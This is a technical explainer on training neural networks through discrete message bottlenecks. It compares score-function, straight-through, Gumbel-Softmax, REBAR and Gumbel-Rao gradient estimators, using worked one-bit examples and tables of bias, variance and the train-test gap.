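# Training through discrete messages: gradient estimators and the train-test gap in learned communication

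## Why a discrete message blocks gradient training

In learned communication, neural networks develop their own code for passing information to one another. In the simplest version, a sender network takes an input and produces a message. A receiver network takes the message, often along with some input of its own, and produces an answer. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce a single loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse. Engineers use this setup to build image codecs, where the sender is an encoder and the receiver is a decoder, as well as digital radio links and pairs of language models that pass text.

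In most of these systems, the message must pass through a discrete bottleneck, a point where information can take only one of finitely many values, such as a word from a list, a bit, or a rounded number. The usual method of training neural networks fails at such a point. Researchers have several substitutes for the missing gradient, but each has a drawback, either during training or when the finished system is used.

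### The referential game

Much of the research uses the referential game, a descendant of the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) uses a simple version. Each round draws two images at random and marks one as the target. The sender gets both images, with the target identified, and outputs one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver gets the symbol and the same two images in random order, and picks one image. If it picks the target, both networks score 1. Otherwise both score 0. The images showed 463 everyday concepts, such as cats and apples, and the vocabulary had 10 or 100 symbols.

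After 50,000 training games, the two networks succeeded in 99 or 100% of test games. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and any meaning they acquire is a convention between the networks. Lewis made this point, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) revisits it for language models. The convention can be crude. One of the two sender designs used only two symbols even when it had a hundred available, and they seemed to roughly separate living from non-living things.

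Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, made the game much harder. The receiver has to find the target among 127 distractors, the sender sees only the target, and the message is a string of up to 14 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The game is still widely used, and *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) describes the one-round version with discrete messages as a standard benchmark.

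### Where the gradient stops

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The forward pass runs the chain from input to output and computes the loss. The backward pass (backpropagation) then works from the loss towards the input, multiplying the derivatives of the steps to find how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Training repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the derivatives multiply, a zero derivative at any step in the chain makes the gradient zero for every weight before it.

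A threshold puts a zero into the chain rule's product of derivatives. Take a unit that outputs 1 when its input is above 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. The output is 1 at an input of 0.7 and still 1 at 0.71, so the derivative is zero. The same holds at every input except 0, where the output jumps and has no derivative. Rounding behaves the same way, since 2.3 and 2.31 both round to 2. So does argmax, the operation that picks the highest-scoring symbol. If three words have the scores 2.0, 1.4 and 0.3, argmax picks the first, and raising the second score to 1.6 doesn't change that. The message changes only when the second score passes 2.0, and then it switches abruptly to the second word. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, describe the problem for binary neurons: the derivative is zero almost everywhere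 and infinite at the threshold, so gradients never flow.

The receiver still gets a usable gradient, because it comes after the message and all of its steps have ordinary derivatives. With standard backpropagation, the receiver would learn to use the arbitrary code from the sender's initial weights as well as it could. The sender's weights would get a gradient of exactly zero, so the code would never improve.

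### An exact gradient, and its price

Randomness gives a way to state the problem properly. Let the sender output a probability for each possible message, and draw the message from those probabilities. Any single draw is still a hard choice, but the loss averaged over all possible draws changes smoothly as the probabilities change. With $x$ for one round of the game, $m$ for a message, $\phi$ for the sender's weights and $\theta$ for the receiver's, the quantity to minimise is the expected loss

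$$L(\phi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_m p_\phi(m\mid x)\,\ell(x,m;\theta)\Big],$$

where $p_\phi(m\mid x)$ is the probability that the sender gives to message $m$, and $\ell(x,m;\theta)$ is the loss that results when the receiver gets that message.

For the receiver this is easy. Its weights appear only inside $\ell$, so it is enough to draw a message, compute the loss and run backpropagation as usual. The sender's weights appear only in the probabilities, and the gradient for them is

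$$\nabla_\phi L=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_m \ell(x,m;\theta)\,\nabla_\phi p_\phi(m\mid x)\Big].$$

This formula is exact and never differentiates through the message. It needs only the loss for each message and the derivative of each probability, both of which are available. But the sum has one term for every message the sender could have produced, and each term requires a separate run of the receiver. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, write the same sum for a single choice among $n$ options and raise the same objection to its $n$ evaluations.

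When the message is one symbol from a vocabulary of ten, the sum has ten terms and is easy to compute. Havrylov and Titov use a vocabulary of 10,000 and messages of up to 14 symbols, which gives $10{,}000^{14} = 10^{56}$ full-length messages. Scoring them all for one round of the game at a billion billion messages per second would take $10^{38}$ seconds, more than $10^{20}$ times the age of the universe. Binary messages have the same problem, since $n$ bits have $2^n$ configurations.

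So training has to estimate the sender's gradient from a few sampled messages, often only one. This asymmetry between sender and receiver persists in very large systems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model, the sender, to describe another model's internal activations in English, and a second, the receiver, to reconstruct the activations from the description. The objective is an expected loss over sampled texts, of the same form as the one above. The paper trains the receiver by ordinary regression on the sampled texts and the sender by reinforcement learning.

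### Why keep the message discrete

A real-valued message would avoid these difficulties, but some systems need a discrete one. The most practical reason is that the link in the finished system has limited bandwidth. A word from a 10,000-word vocabulary carries about 13.3 bits, so a 14-word message carries at most 186 bits, which would fit into six ordinary 32-bit numbers. The soft message that can replace it in training has 10,000 real numbers for every word, so a pair of networks trained with it can come to depend on capacity that they will not have later. Digital hardware imposes a similar limit, because files and digital radio links carry bits. Bengio and colleagues also wanted gates that switch off parts of a network to save computation. Such a gate must output exactly 0, because even an output of 0.03 saves no computation.

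Discrete messages also resemble natural language, which *Emergent Language*, a review by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), gives as the reason the discrete case matters most. The review covers 181 publications on codes that artificial agents develop for themselves. Its table of channel types lists 131 publications with discrete channels only, 22 with continuous channels only and 12 with both. Discrete codes are also easier to measure. In *Compression Through Time*, Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026) gave a recurrent network a state of plus and minus ones. Ten units could then take only 1,024 states, so simple counting was enough to estimate how much information the state held.

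Discrete text can also be readable, which was the point of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' language-model pair, but readability is not guaranteed. Their loss does not require intelligible descriptions, so they rely on a warm start from written summaries and a penalty during training to keep the descriptions intelligible. Denamganaï proves that consistently relabelling the messages leaves every reconstruction score unchanged if the receiver undoes the relabelling before reconstructing.

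The strongest reason for caution about continuous channels comes from Lazaridou and Baroni's *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020). They point out that a vector connecting two networks is just another layer of activations, so the "two agents" are one large network with a narrow layer in the middle, and each has access to the other's internal states. In their view, the discrete bottleneck makes a simulation genuinely multi-agent because each agent then has to treat the other as part of its environment, as people do.

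How much this matters depends on the purpose. For a researcher who wants to know how a language could arise between separate individuals, training a merged network is close to running a different experiment. For someone who only wants two models to do a task well, merging may be an advantage. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pass hidden states between language models because converting them to text discards information. The distinction is also less sharp in practice than Lazaridou and Baroni's contrast suggests, since a system can use discrete messages and still train as a single network. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), direct connections carried gradients between the agents during training, and discrete messages replaced those connections in use.

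### Four families of estimator

Score-function estimators, known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE, sample a discrete message, measure the loss, and make that message more or less likely accordingly. They don't need a derivative through the message, and their gradient estimates are correct on average, but individual estimates vary widely.

Reparameterisation writes the random sample as a differentiable function of the sender's outputs and independent noise, so that gradients can pass back through the sample to the sender. It is the default for continuous random variables, but He and Wu (2026) prove in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* that no estimator of this kind is exact for every differentiable loss when the variable is one of the common discrete ones.

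During training, relaxation replaces the discrete choice with a continuous approximation, called a soft message, that has useful derivatives. In Gumbel-Softmax, the best-known version, a weighted blend of all the words replaces the single word, and a temperature setting controls how closely the blend resembles one word. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes the blend as a differentiable proxy for the discrete sample.

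Straight-through estimators use the hard message in the forward pass and the derivative of a smooth function in the backward pass. In the version that Bengio and colleagues took from a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, the backward pass treats the threshold as if its output were equal to its input.

### Bias, variance and the train-test gap

These methods can go wrong in three separate ways, two of which concern the gradient. Suppose a researcher freezes the weights of both networks and computes the gradient estimate a thousand times, with fresh random draws each time. The bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true gradient, and the variance is how widely the estimates scatter around their average. Drawing more samples per step reduces the variance but not the bias. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) explain in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*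 that an unbiased estimate allows a guarantee that the optimisation converges, and a low-variance one allows larger steps and so faster training.

The train-test gap is the change in a trained pair's performance when the hard messages of actual use replace the soft messages of training. One can measure it without computing a gradient, by running the pair with each kind of message.

Score-function estimators are unbiased and avoid this train-test gap because they train on hard messages, but they have high variance. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) explains that the gradient of a relaxation is an unbiased estimate for the relaxed loss but a biased one for the original loss. Training can therefore minimise the relaxed loss without minimising the original one, and the difference shows up when discrete messages replace the soft ones. Havrylov and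 Titov lost up to 20% of their communication success when they made this switch. They attributed the loss partly to their receiver, a recurrent network that reads the message word by word and can behave quite differently on discrete words than on the blends it trained with.

Straight-through methods close this gap because the receiver gets hard messages in both training and use, but their gradients are still biased. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) keeps its simulated reaction events exactly discrete and relaxes only the backward pass. It argues that optimisation needs only a useful descent direction, and reports that the gradients worked across its applications. Mohamed and colleagues also accept that biased estimators can be useful, but say they need more care.

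An example from *AAC* (2026), a paper on compressing the distance tables that speed up shortest-path search, shows how biased the straight-through gradient can be. A selector chooses between two numbers, 2 and −1, and the goal is to make the absolute value of the chosen number as large as possible, so the first option is better. The selector currently gives the first option a weight of 0.4 and the second a weight of 0.6. A soft blend of the two equals 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, and its absolute value grows at a rate of 3 as weight moves to the first option, so the soft gradient is +3, which points the right way. The straight-through method instead uses only the second option, −1. At −1, the absolute value grows as the number becomes more negative, so the estimated gradient is −3 and the update moves weight away from the better option.

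Random sampling does not fix the straight-through estimate here. If the selector drew its option according to the weights, the estimate would be +3 in 40% of draws and −3 in the other 60%. This averages to −0.6, while the true derivative of the expected score is +1. Averaging over more draws would only bring the estimate closer to −0.6, which has the wrong sign. The forward pass is discrete throughout, so there is no train-test gap.

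## A one-bit message worked by hand: four gradient estimators compared

A single bit is the smallest discrete message, so the exact gradient and the bias and variance of each estimator can be worked out by hand. The example comes from *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017), which uses it to show the harm a biased gradient can do. The sender has one weight, $\theta$. It sends $b=1$ with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$ and $b=0$ otherwise, where $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A fixed loss, $f(b)=(b-0.45)^2$, stands in for the receiver.

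A bit can never equal 0.45, so some loss is unavoidable. Sending 1 costs 0.3025 and sending 0 costs 0.2025, so the best sender always sends 0. The expected loss is

$$L(\theta)=0.3025\,p+0.2025\,(1-p)=0.2025+0.1\,p.$$

The derivative of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, so the exact gradient is $0.1\,p(1-p)$, which equals 0.025 at $p=0.5$. The gradient is positive at every $p$ between 0 and 1, so gradient descent always lowers $\theta$ and the sender moves towards sending only zeros.

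Finding this gradient took two evaluations of the loss, one for each value of the bit. Each estimator below makes do with one.

### The score-function estimator

The exact gradient of the last section is a sum over messages of the loss times $\nabla p(m)$, the derivative of the message's probability. Sampling can estimate an average over messages, but this sum is not yet an average, because $\nabla p(m)$ stands where a probability should be. One identity repairs that. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p(m)=\nabla p(m)/p(m)$, so $\nabla p(m)=p(m)\,\nabla\log p(m)$, and therefore

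$$\sum_m \ell(m)\,\nabla p(m)=\sum_m p(m)\,\ell(m)\,\nabla\log p(m)=\mathbb{E}_m\big[\ell(m)\,\nabla\log p(m)\big].$$

The gradient estimate is the loss of a sampled message multiplied by the gradient of that message's log-probability. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the method REINFORCE and proved that its average update never points against the gradient of the expected reward.

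For the single bit, $\log p$ has derivative $1-p$ and $\log(1-p)$ has derivative $-p$. Both cases fit the expression $b-p$, so the estimate is

$$\hat g_{\text{score}}=(b-0.45)^2\,(b-p).$$

At $p=0.5$, a draw of $b=1$ gives $0.3025\times0.5=0.151$ and a draw of $b=0$ gives $0.2025\times(-0.5)=-0.101$. Their average is 0.025, the exact gradient, but each draw is far from that value and half of them have the wrong sign. The standard deviation is 0.126, five times the gradient, so reducing the standard error to a fifth of the gradient would take about 640 draws.

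Most of this scatter arises because the estimate multiplies $\pm0.5$ by the whole loss, including a large part that the two losses share and that has no bearing on which bit is better. Adding 10 to every loss would leave the true gradient unchanged but change the two estimates to 5.15 and −5.10.

A baseline removes the common part. Since $b-p$ averages to zero, subtracting any constant $c$ from the loss leaves the average estimate unchanged:

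$$\hat g_{\text{baseline}}=\big((b-0.45)^2-c\big)(b-p).$$

If $c$ is set to 0.2525, the expected loss at $p=0.5$, then a draw of 1 gives the estimate $0.05\times0.5=0.025$ and a draw of 0 gives $(-0.05)\times(-0.5)=0.025$. Every draw now returns the exact gradient, so the variance is zero.

That result does not generalise. Bengio and colleagues derived the baseline with the lowest variance for a binary unit, an average of the losses weighted by $(b-p)^2$. In this example it equals $0.3025(1-p)+0.2025\,p$ and eliminates the variance at every $p$. But computing it requires both losses, which are enough to compute the gradient directly. A practical baseline is a running average of past losses, which Williams's theorem permits as long as the average does not depend on the bit just drawn. If that average has settled on the expected loss, which is 0.2825 at $p=0.8$, the standard deviation there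 falls from 0.089 to 0.024, still larger than the true gradient of 0.016.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator uses information that the score-function estimator ignores, namely the slope of the loss. The forward pass sends the hard bit. The backward pass takes the slope of the loss at that bit, $f'(b)=2(b-0.45)$, and carries it back to $\theta$ as if the bit had been the smooth quantity $p$:

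$$\hat g_{\text{ST}}=2(b-0.45)\,p(1-p).$$

Bengio and colleagues tried this version and one without the factor $p(1-p)$, and got better results without it. The factor changes the size of the update but never its sign. Keeping it here makes the estimate directly comparable with the exact gradient.

The slope is 1.1 at $b=1$ and −0.9 at $b=0$, so its average over draws is $1.1p-0.9(1-p)=2(p-0.45)$, and the average estimate is $2(p-0.45)\,p(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$ this is 0.025, which equals the true gradient only by coincidence. At $p=0.8$ it is 0.112, seven times the true 0.016. At $p=0.2$ it is −0.080, but the true gradient is still +0.016, so training would push the sender towards the worse bit.

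The average estimate is zero at $p=0.45$, and the updates on either side push $p$ back there. Training therefore settles on a sender that sends a 1 in 45% of rounds, with an expected loss of 0.2475, compared with the best achievable loss of 0.2025. A deployed system that always sent the likelier bit would still send 0 and get the best loss, but the training signal would have done nothing to make that choice safe.

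Bengio and colleagues wrote that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but this can fail even for a single neuron. The sign is right when the loss only rises or only falls between the two bit values, because the slopes at both ends then have the same sign as the true difference in loss. Here the loss falls from $b=0$ to $b=0.45$ and then rises, so the slope at $b=0$ points towards a minimum that no bit can reach. The average estimate is the exact gradient of $(p-0.45)^2$, the loss of a system that sends the probability itself.

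For a bit, $b^2=b$, so the losses $(b-0.45)^2$ and $0.2025+0.1b$ are equal for both possible messages. The straight-through estimate for the second form is $0.1\,p(1-p)$ on every draw, with no bias and no variance. Two receivers that behave identically on all real messages can thus produce sender gradients of opposite sign, depending on how their formulas interpolate between 0 and 1. A neural receiver also interpolates in some way between the messages, and hard-message training never tests this directly.

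*Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) obtained the straight-through method by replacing the loss with a straight-line approximation around the sample, which explains why curvature causes the error. He and Wu turn the same observation into a design rule: choose weights for the slopes so that the estimate is exact for all polynomials up to some degree. Applying their conditions to one bit, with degree two, gives a weight of $(1-p)/2$ for the slope at 1 and $p/2$ for the slope at 0. The average estimate is then

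$$p\cdot\tfrac{1-p}{2}\cdot1.1-(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{p}{2}\cdot0.9=0.1\,p(1-p),$$

which is exact for this loss at every $p$. ReinMax, an estimator for choices among many symbols, is also exact for quadratic losses. A loss with stronger curvature would bring the bias back.

### When straight-through has low variance

*MuProp* (2015) describes the straight-through estimator as biased but low-variance, and *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* says the whole family tends to have low variance. In the one-bit example at $p=0.5$, however, the two possible straight-through estimates are 0.275 and −0.225. Their standard deviation is 0.25, about twice the 0.126 of the score-function estimator without a baseline.

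Longer messages reverse the ranking. Suppose the sender emits $d$ independent bits, each with its own weight and $p=0.5$, and the loss is the sum of $(b_i-0.45)^2$ over the bits. The true gradient for each weight is still 0.025. The straight-through estimate for a bit depends only on the slope at that bit, so its standard deviation stays at 0.25 for any message length. The score-function estimate multiplies each $b_i-p$ by the total loss, so it is also affected by random fluctuations in all the other bits. With the expected total loss as baseline, its standard deviation is $0.025\sqrt{d-1}$, which is zero for one bit, equals the straight-through figure at 101 bits, and is ten times as large at 10,001 bits. Its variance therefore grows linearly with message length, the general rule that *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* gives for score-function estimators.

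The variance of straight-through estimates also depends on the shape of the loss. The estimates vary because the slope of the loss differs between messages, and in the one-bit example the two slopes have opposite signs. With a smooth loss whose slope is nearly the same at every likely message, the estimates barely vary. It is therefore reasonable to expect low variance with long messages and gently curved losses, but not with a short message and a receiver that reacts sharply to it.

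### Reparameterisation, and the gradient it loses

For a continuous message, reparameterisation is a simple way to get an unbiased gradient. A sample from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ can be written as $\mu+s\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is drawn from the standard normal. The sample then has ordinary derivatives with respect to $\mu$ and $s$.

A bit can be sampled in a similar way. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, form the noise $\ell=\log u-\log(1-u)$, and send 1 if $\theta+\ell>0$. This condition is equivalent to $u>1-p$, so the bit is 1 with probability $p$. But because the last step is a threshold, the derivative of the bit with respect to $\theta$ is zero for a fixed $u$. The gradient estimate is therefore 0 on every draw, which makes it useless even though it has no variance.

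Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 0.01 flips the bit from 0 to 1 in about 0.25% of draws. Each flip raises the loss by 0.1, so the average loss rises by 0.00025, which is the gradient, 0.025, times the step, 0.01. The whole gradient comes from these rare jumps, and a derivative taken at a fixed $u$ misses them. Sornwanee (2026), in *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective*, multiplies the loss by a factor that shrinks to zero as $\theta+\ell$ approaches the threshold. The product no longer jumps when the bit flips, and its ordinary derivative is an unbiased estimate of the gradient from one evaluation of the loss.

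### From Gumbel noise to a soft message

The more common remedy is to soften the threshold, starting from the Gumbel-max trick. To sample a message from $n$ symbols with probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, the trick draws $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each symbol, computes the Gumbel noise $G_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, and sends the symbol with the largest $\log\pi_i+G_i$.

To see why this picks symbol $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, write $E_i=-\log u_i$, which follows the exponential distribution, the standard model of a random waiting time. Then $\log\pi_i+G_i=-\log(E_i/\pi_i)$, so the largest total belongs to the symbol with the shortest waiting time $T_i=E_i/\pi_i$. This is a race between $n$ alarm clocks, where clock $i$ rings at rate $\pi_i$. The chance that clock $i$ rings first is

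$$\int_0^\infty \pi_i e^{-\pi_i t}\prod_{j\neq i}e^{-\pi_j t}\,dt=\frac{\pi_i}{\sum_j\pi_j}=\pi_i.$$

All the randomness is now in the noise, but taking the maximum still blocks the gradient. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, independently replaced it with a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

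$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+G_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Suppose the three words from the last section, with scores 2.0, 1.4 and 0.3, receive noise of 0.2, 1.1 and −0.4. The totals are 2.2, 2.5 and −0.1, so the hard message is the second word. At temperature $\tau = 1$, the soft message is a blend of the three words with weights 0.41, 0.55 and 0.04. At $\tau = 0.1$ the weights are 0.05, 0.95 and 0.00, close to the hard message, and at $\tau = 10$ they are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28, close to uniform.

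With two symbols only the difference between the two noise terms matters, and that difference has the same distribution as the $\ell$ above. The soft bit is therefore

$$y=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta+\ell}{\tau}\right),$$

and its gradient estimate, by the ordinary chain rule, is

$$\hat g_{\text{GS}}=2(y-0.45)\,\frac{y(1-y)}{\tau}.$$

At $\theta=0$ and $\tau=1$ the soft bit $y$ is simply $u$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The average estimate is then $\int_0^1 2(u-0.45)\,u(1-u)\,du=\tfrac16-0.15=0.0167$, two thirds of the true value, and the standard deviation is 0.069, about half that of the score-function estimator. Similar integrals give the other temperatures:

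| Temperature | Mean estimate at $p=0.5$ (exact: 0.0250) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0167 | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 0.0215 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 0.0248 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.0250 | 0.94 |

As the temperature falls, the bias shrinks but the noise grows. At a low temperature the sigmoid is almost a step, so most draws land on its flat parts and give an estimate near zero, while the few that land on the steep part give very large ones. The standard deviation grows roughly as $0.094/\sqrt{\tau}$. Training often starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually, as *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* recommends, although Maddison and colleagues kept theirs fixed and did not find that lowering it mattered much in their experiments.

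The bias at high temperature changes where training ends. At temperature 1 the relaxed loss, the average of $(y-0.45)^2$, has a minimum of about 0.08 near $p=0.38$. This is well below 0.2025, the lowest expected loss a hard bit can reach, because soft messages near 0.45 have almost no loss. Hard bits from the same sender have an expected loss of about 0.24. In experiments by Tucker and colleagues, the relaxed estimator settled on a sender that still chose at random, while the unbiased estimators found the deterministic answer. Lowering the temperature fixed this on this problem. Their method, REBAR, uses the relaxation to reduce the variance of the score-function estimate without adding bias.

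### Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax

The remaining estimator sends the hard bit forward and differentiates the soft one, using the same noise $\ell$ for both:

$$\hat g_{\text{STGS}}=2(b-0.45)\,\frac{y(1-y)}{\tau},\qquad b=1\text{ if }\theta+\ell>0,\text{ otherwise }0.$$

In code this takes one line. Neural network libraries have a stop-gradient operation, which passes a number forward unchanged and gives it a derivative of zero. The program sends $\text{stopgrad}(b-y)+y$. If $b=1$ and $y=0.7$, the receiver gets $0.3+0.7=1$, and the backward pass differentiates only the $y$ outside the stop-gradient. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, use the same method to differentiate simulations of firms and epidemics without changing what the simulations compute.

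The mismatch between the two passes introduces bias. With $b=1$ and $y=0.7$, the estimator takes the slope of the loss at 1, where it is 1.1, but takes the slope of the message at 0.7, where the loss has slope 0.5. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, shows that the error is proportional to the distance between the hard and soft samples.

Lower temperatures shrink that distance, and Wang and Bui accordingly say they give low bias but high variance. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* calls its low-temperature gradients effectively unbiased. For one bit, as the temperature approaches zero, only draws close to the threshold contribute, and half of them fall on each side, so the average estimate tends to $\tfrac12\big(f'(0)+f'(1)\big)\,p(1-p)$. This is exact for a quadratic loss. For the loss $b^3$, which equals $b$ on a real bit,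 the true gradient is $p(1-p)$ and the limit is 1.5 times that. The remaining bias therefore depends on the receiver's curvature, and lowering the temperature further won't remove it. The fully soft estimator doesn't have this bias in the limit, because it averages the slope along the whole path from 0 to 1.

The next table gives the average estimate at three values of $p$, with temperature 1 for both Gumbel methods.

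| Estimator | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ | Standard deviation at $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Score-function, no baseline | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.126 |
| Straight-through | −0.080 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.250 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | −0.023 | 0.017 | 0.051 | 0.069 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | −0.050 | 0.017 | 0.078 | 0.183 |

All three biased methods have the wrong sign at $p=0.2$. A test at $p=0.5$ alone would have missed it.

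### Four objects through a one-bit channel

Showing the train-test gap takes a slightly larger example, because the gap concerns what the receiver learns to read. Suppose the sender must tell the receiver which of four equally likely objects it saw, and the channel in the finished system carries one bit. During training the channel is soft and can carry any number between 0 and 1. The sender can learn to send 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the four objects, and the receiver can learn to tell those numbers apart, which gives a training accuracy of 100%.

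In use, the system thresholds the message at 0.5, so the four messages become 0, 0, 1 and 1. The receiver can make only one guess per message, so with two possible messages it can identify at most two of the four objects. Retraining the receiver can't raise this limit, because objects that share a message can't be told apart. The soft system's gradient was correct throughout training, but the soft channel carried the $\log_2 4=2$ bits needed to identify four objects, and the thresholded channel carries only $\log_2 2=1$.

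Gumbel noise does not prevent this if the temperature is high. At temperature 10, the sender can centre its soft messages on the same four numbers with $\theta=-13.9$, $-4.1$, $4.1$ and $13.9$. Dividing by 10 shrinks the noise along with the weights, so a receiver that knows the centres picks the right object about 98% of the time. Hard bits from the same weights are almost always 0, 0, 1 and 1, so accuracy drops to about half.

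Maddison and colleagues identified this danger when they introduced the relaxation: a soft node with $n$ states can carry much more than $\log_2 n$ bits if its values can cluster at a precise point between the extremes. They proved that no such cluster can form when the temperature is at most $1/(n-1)$, which is 1 for a bit. In one of their experiments, a network with layers of binary units completed the lower half of a handwritten digit from its upper half. Above a certain temperature, the units settled on in-between values, and the hard network's loss rose away from the soft network's. The temperature limit constrains the shape of the distribution but does not guarantee performance. The one-bit sender above trained at temperature 1, exactly at the limit, and its relaxed loss was still only a third of its hard loss.

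Hard messages in the forward pass avoid the problem, but training can also start with soft messages and switch to hard ones later. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* trained its largest network, with 203,796 parameters, on soft samples for the first 16 of 80 epochs (passes through the data), because the discrete loss was too flat early in training to give a useful signal. It then switched to hard samples with the straight-through gradient, so that the final weights suited the exact discrete system.

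The last table compares the methods. "Evaluations" is the number of times the receiver runs for one estimate, and the gap column assumes that the finished system draws its hard messages the same way as in training.

| Estimator | Value the receiver gets in training | What the backward pass differentiates | Bias | Train-test gap | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | Every possible message in turn | The probability of each message | None | None | 2 for one bit, $2^d$ for $d$ bits |
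| Score-function, with or without a baseline | Hard sample | The log-probability of the sample; the loss needs no derivative | None | None | 1 |
| Straight-through | Hard sample | The loss at the hard sample, then the probability $p$ (or the identity) | Yes, unless the loss is linear | None | 1 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | Soft sample $y$ | The loss at $y$, then $y$ itself | Yes; fades as the temperature falls, while variance grows | Yes; can be large at high temperature | 1 |
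| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | Hard sample | The loss at the hard sample, then the soft sample $y$ | Yes; at low temperature it vanishes for a bit with a quadratic loss, but not in general | None | 1 |

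## Measuring bias, variance and the train-test gap: discrete autoencoders and logic-gate networks

Researchers can also check these estimators against the exact gradient inside a real neural network if the message is short. The usual test is a discrete autoencoder, in which the sender compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into a few symbols and the receiver redraws the picture from them. A common small version sends four symbols from an alphabet of eight, which allows $8^4=4{,}096$ messages, or 12 bits. Running the receiver on all of them gives the exact gradient.

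In the autoencoder comparisons below, the receiver trains on hard symbols, so there is no train-test gap and differences in the final loss come from the gradient. Measuring the gap requires a system that trains with soft values and runs with hard ones, such as a network of logic gates.

### REBAR: the soft message as a moving baseline

A constant baseline removes only the part of the loss that all messages share. REBAR, the method of Tucker and colleagues, instead subtracts the loss of a soft message matched to each sampled hard message. If the receiver reacts similarly to both, little is left after the subtraction, and the estimate varies less. The subtracted loss is called a control variate. With the best scaling, a control variate that has correlation $\rho$ with the estimate leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of it.

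A baseline that depends on the draw would normally bias the average, and REBAR adds terms that cancel this bias. For one bit, let $b$ be the hard bit and $y$ the soft bit made from the same noise. Let $\tilde y$ be a second soft bit, made from fresh noise restricted to values that would have produced the same $b$. With a scaling factor $\eta$, the estimate is

$$\hat g_{\text{REBAR}}=\big(f(b)-\eta f(\tilde y)\big)(b-p)+\eta\,\frac{\partial f(y)}{\partial\theta}-\eta\,\frac{\partial f(\tilde y)}{\partial\theta}.$$

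We can generate a soft bit by drawing the noise directly, or by drawing the hard bit first and then noise consistent with it. Both routes give the same average loss, so they must also give the same derivative of that average. The direct route gives $\partial f(y)/\partial\theta$. The other route gives two terms, $f(\tilde y)(b-p)$ and $\partial f(\tilde y)/\partial\theta$, because $\theta$ affects both the probability of each bit and the soft value that follows from it. The three terms with $\eta$ therefore cancel on average, leaving only the unbiased score-function estimate.

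The cancellation works at every temperature, so training can adjust the temperature to minimise the variance without introducing bias, as the survey *Latent Variable Modelling Using Variational Autoencoders* (2022) points out. RELAX, which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2018, goes further and trains a neural network to serve as the control variate. REBAR requires extra computation because its formula needs the receiver's loss at $b$, $y$ and $\tilde y$.

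### Gumbel-Rao: averaging over the noise

The straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimate varies with both the sampled symbol and the noise that produced it. The receiver gets only the symbol, so the variance that the noise adds for a given symbol has no benefit.

Gumbel-Rao, the method of *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, removes most of this variance. It draws a symbol and runs the receiver once. It then draws many sets of noise that would all have produced that symbol, and averages the backward pass through the soft sample over them. A formula generates this noise directly, so no draws need to be discarded. By the Rao-Blackwell theorem, this averaging keeps the mean of the gradient estimate and never raises its variance. Because the mean is unchanged, the bias of straight-through Gumbel-Softmax remains.

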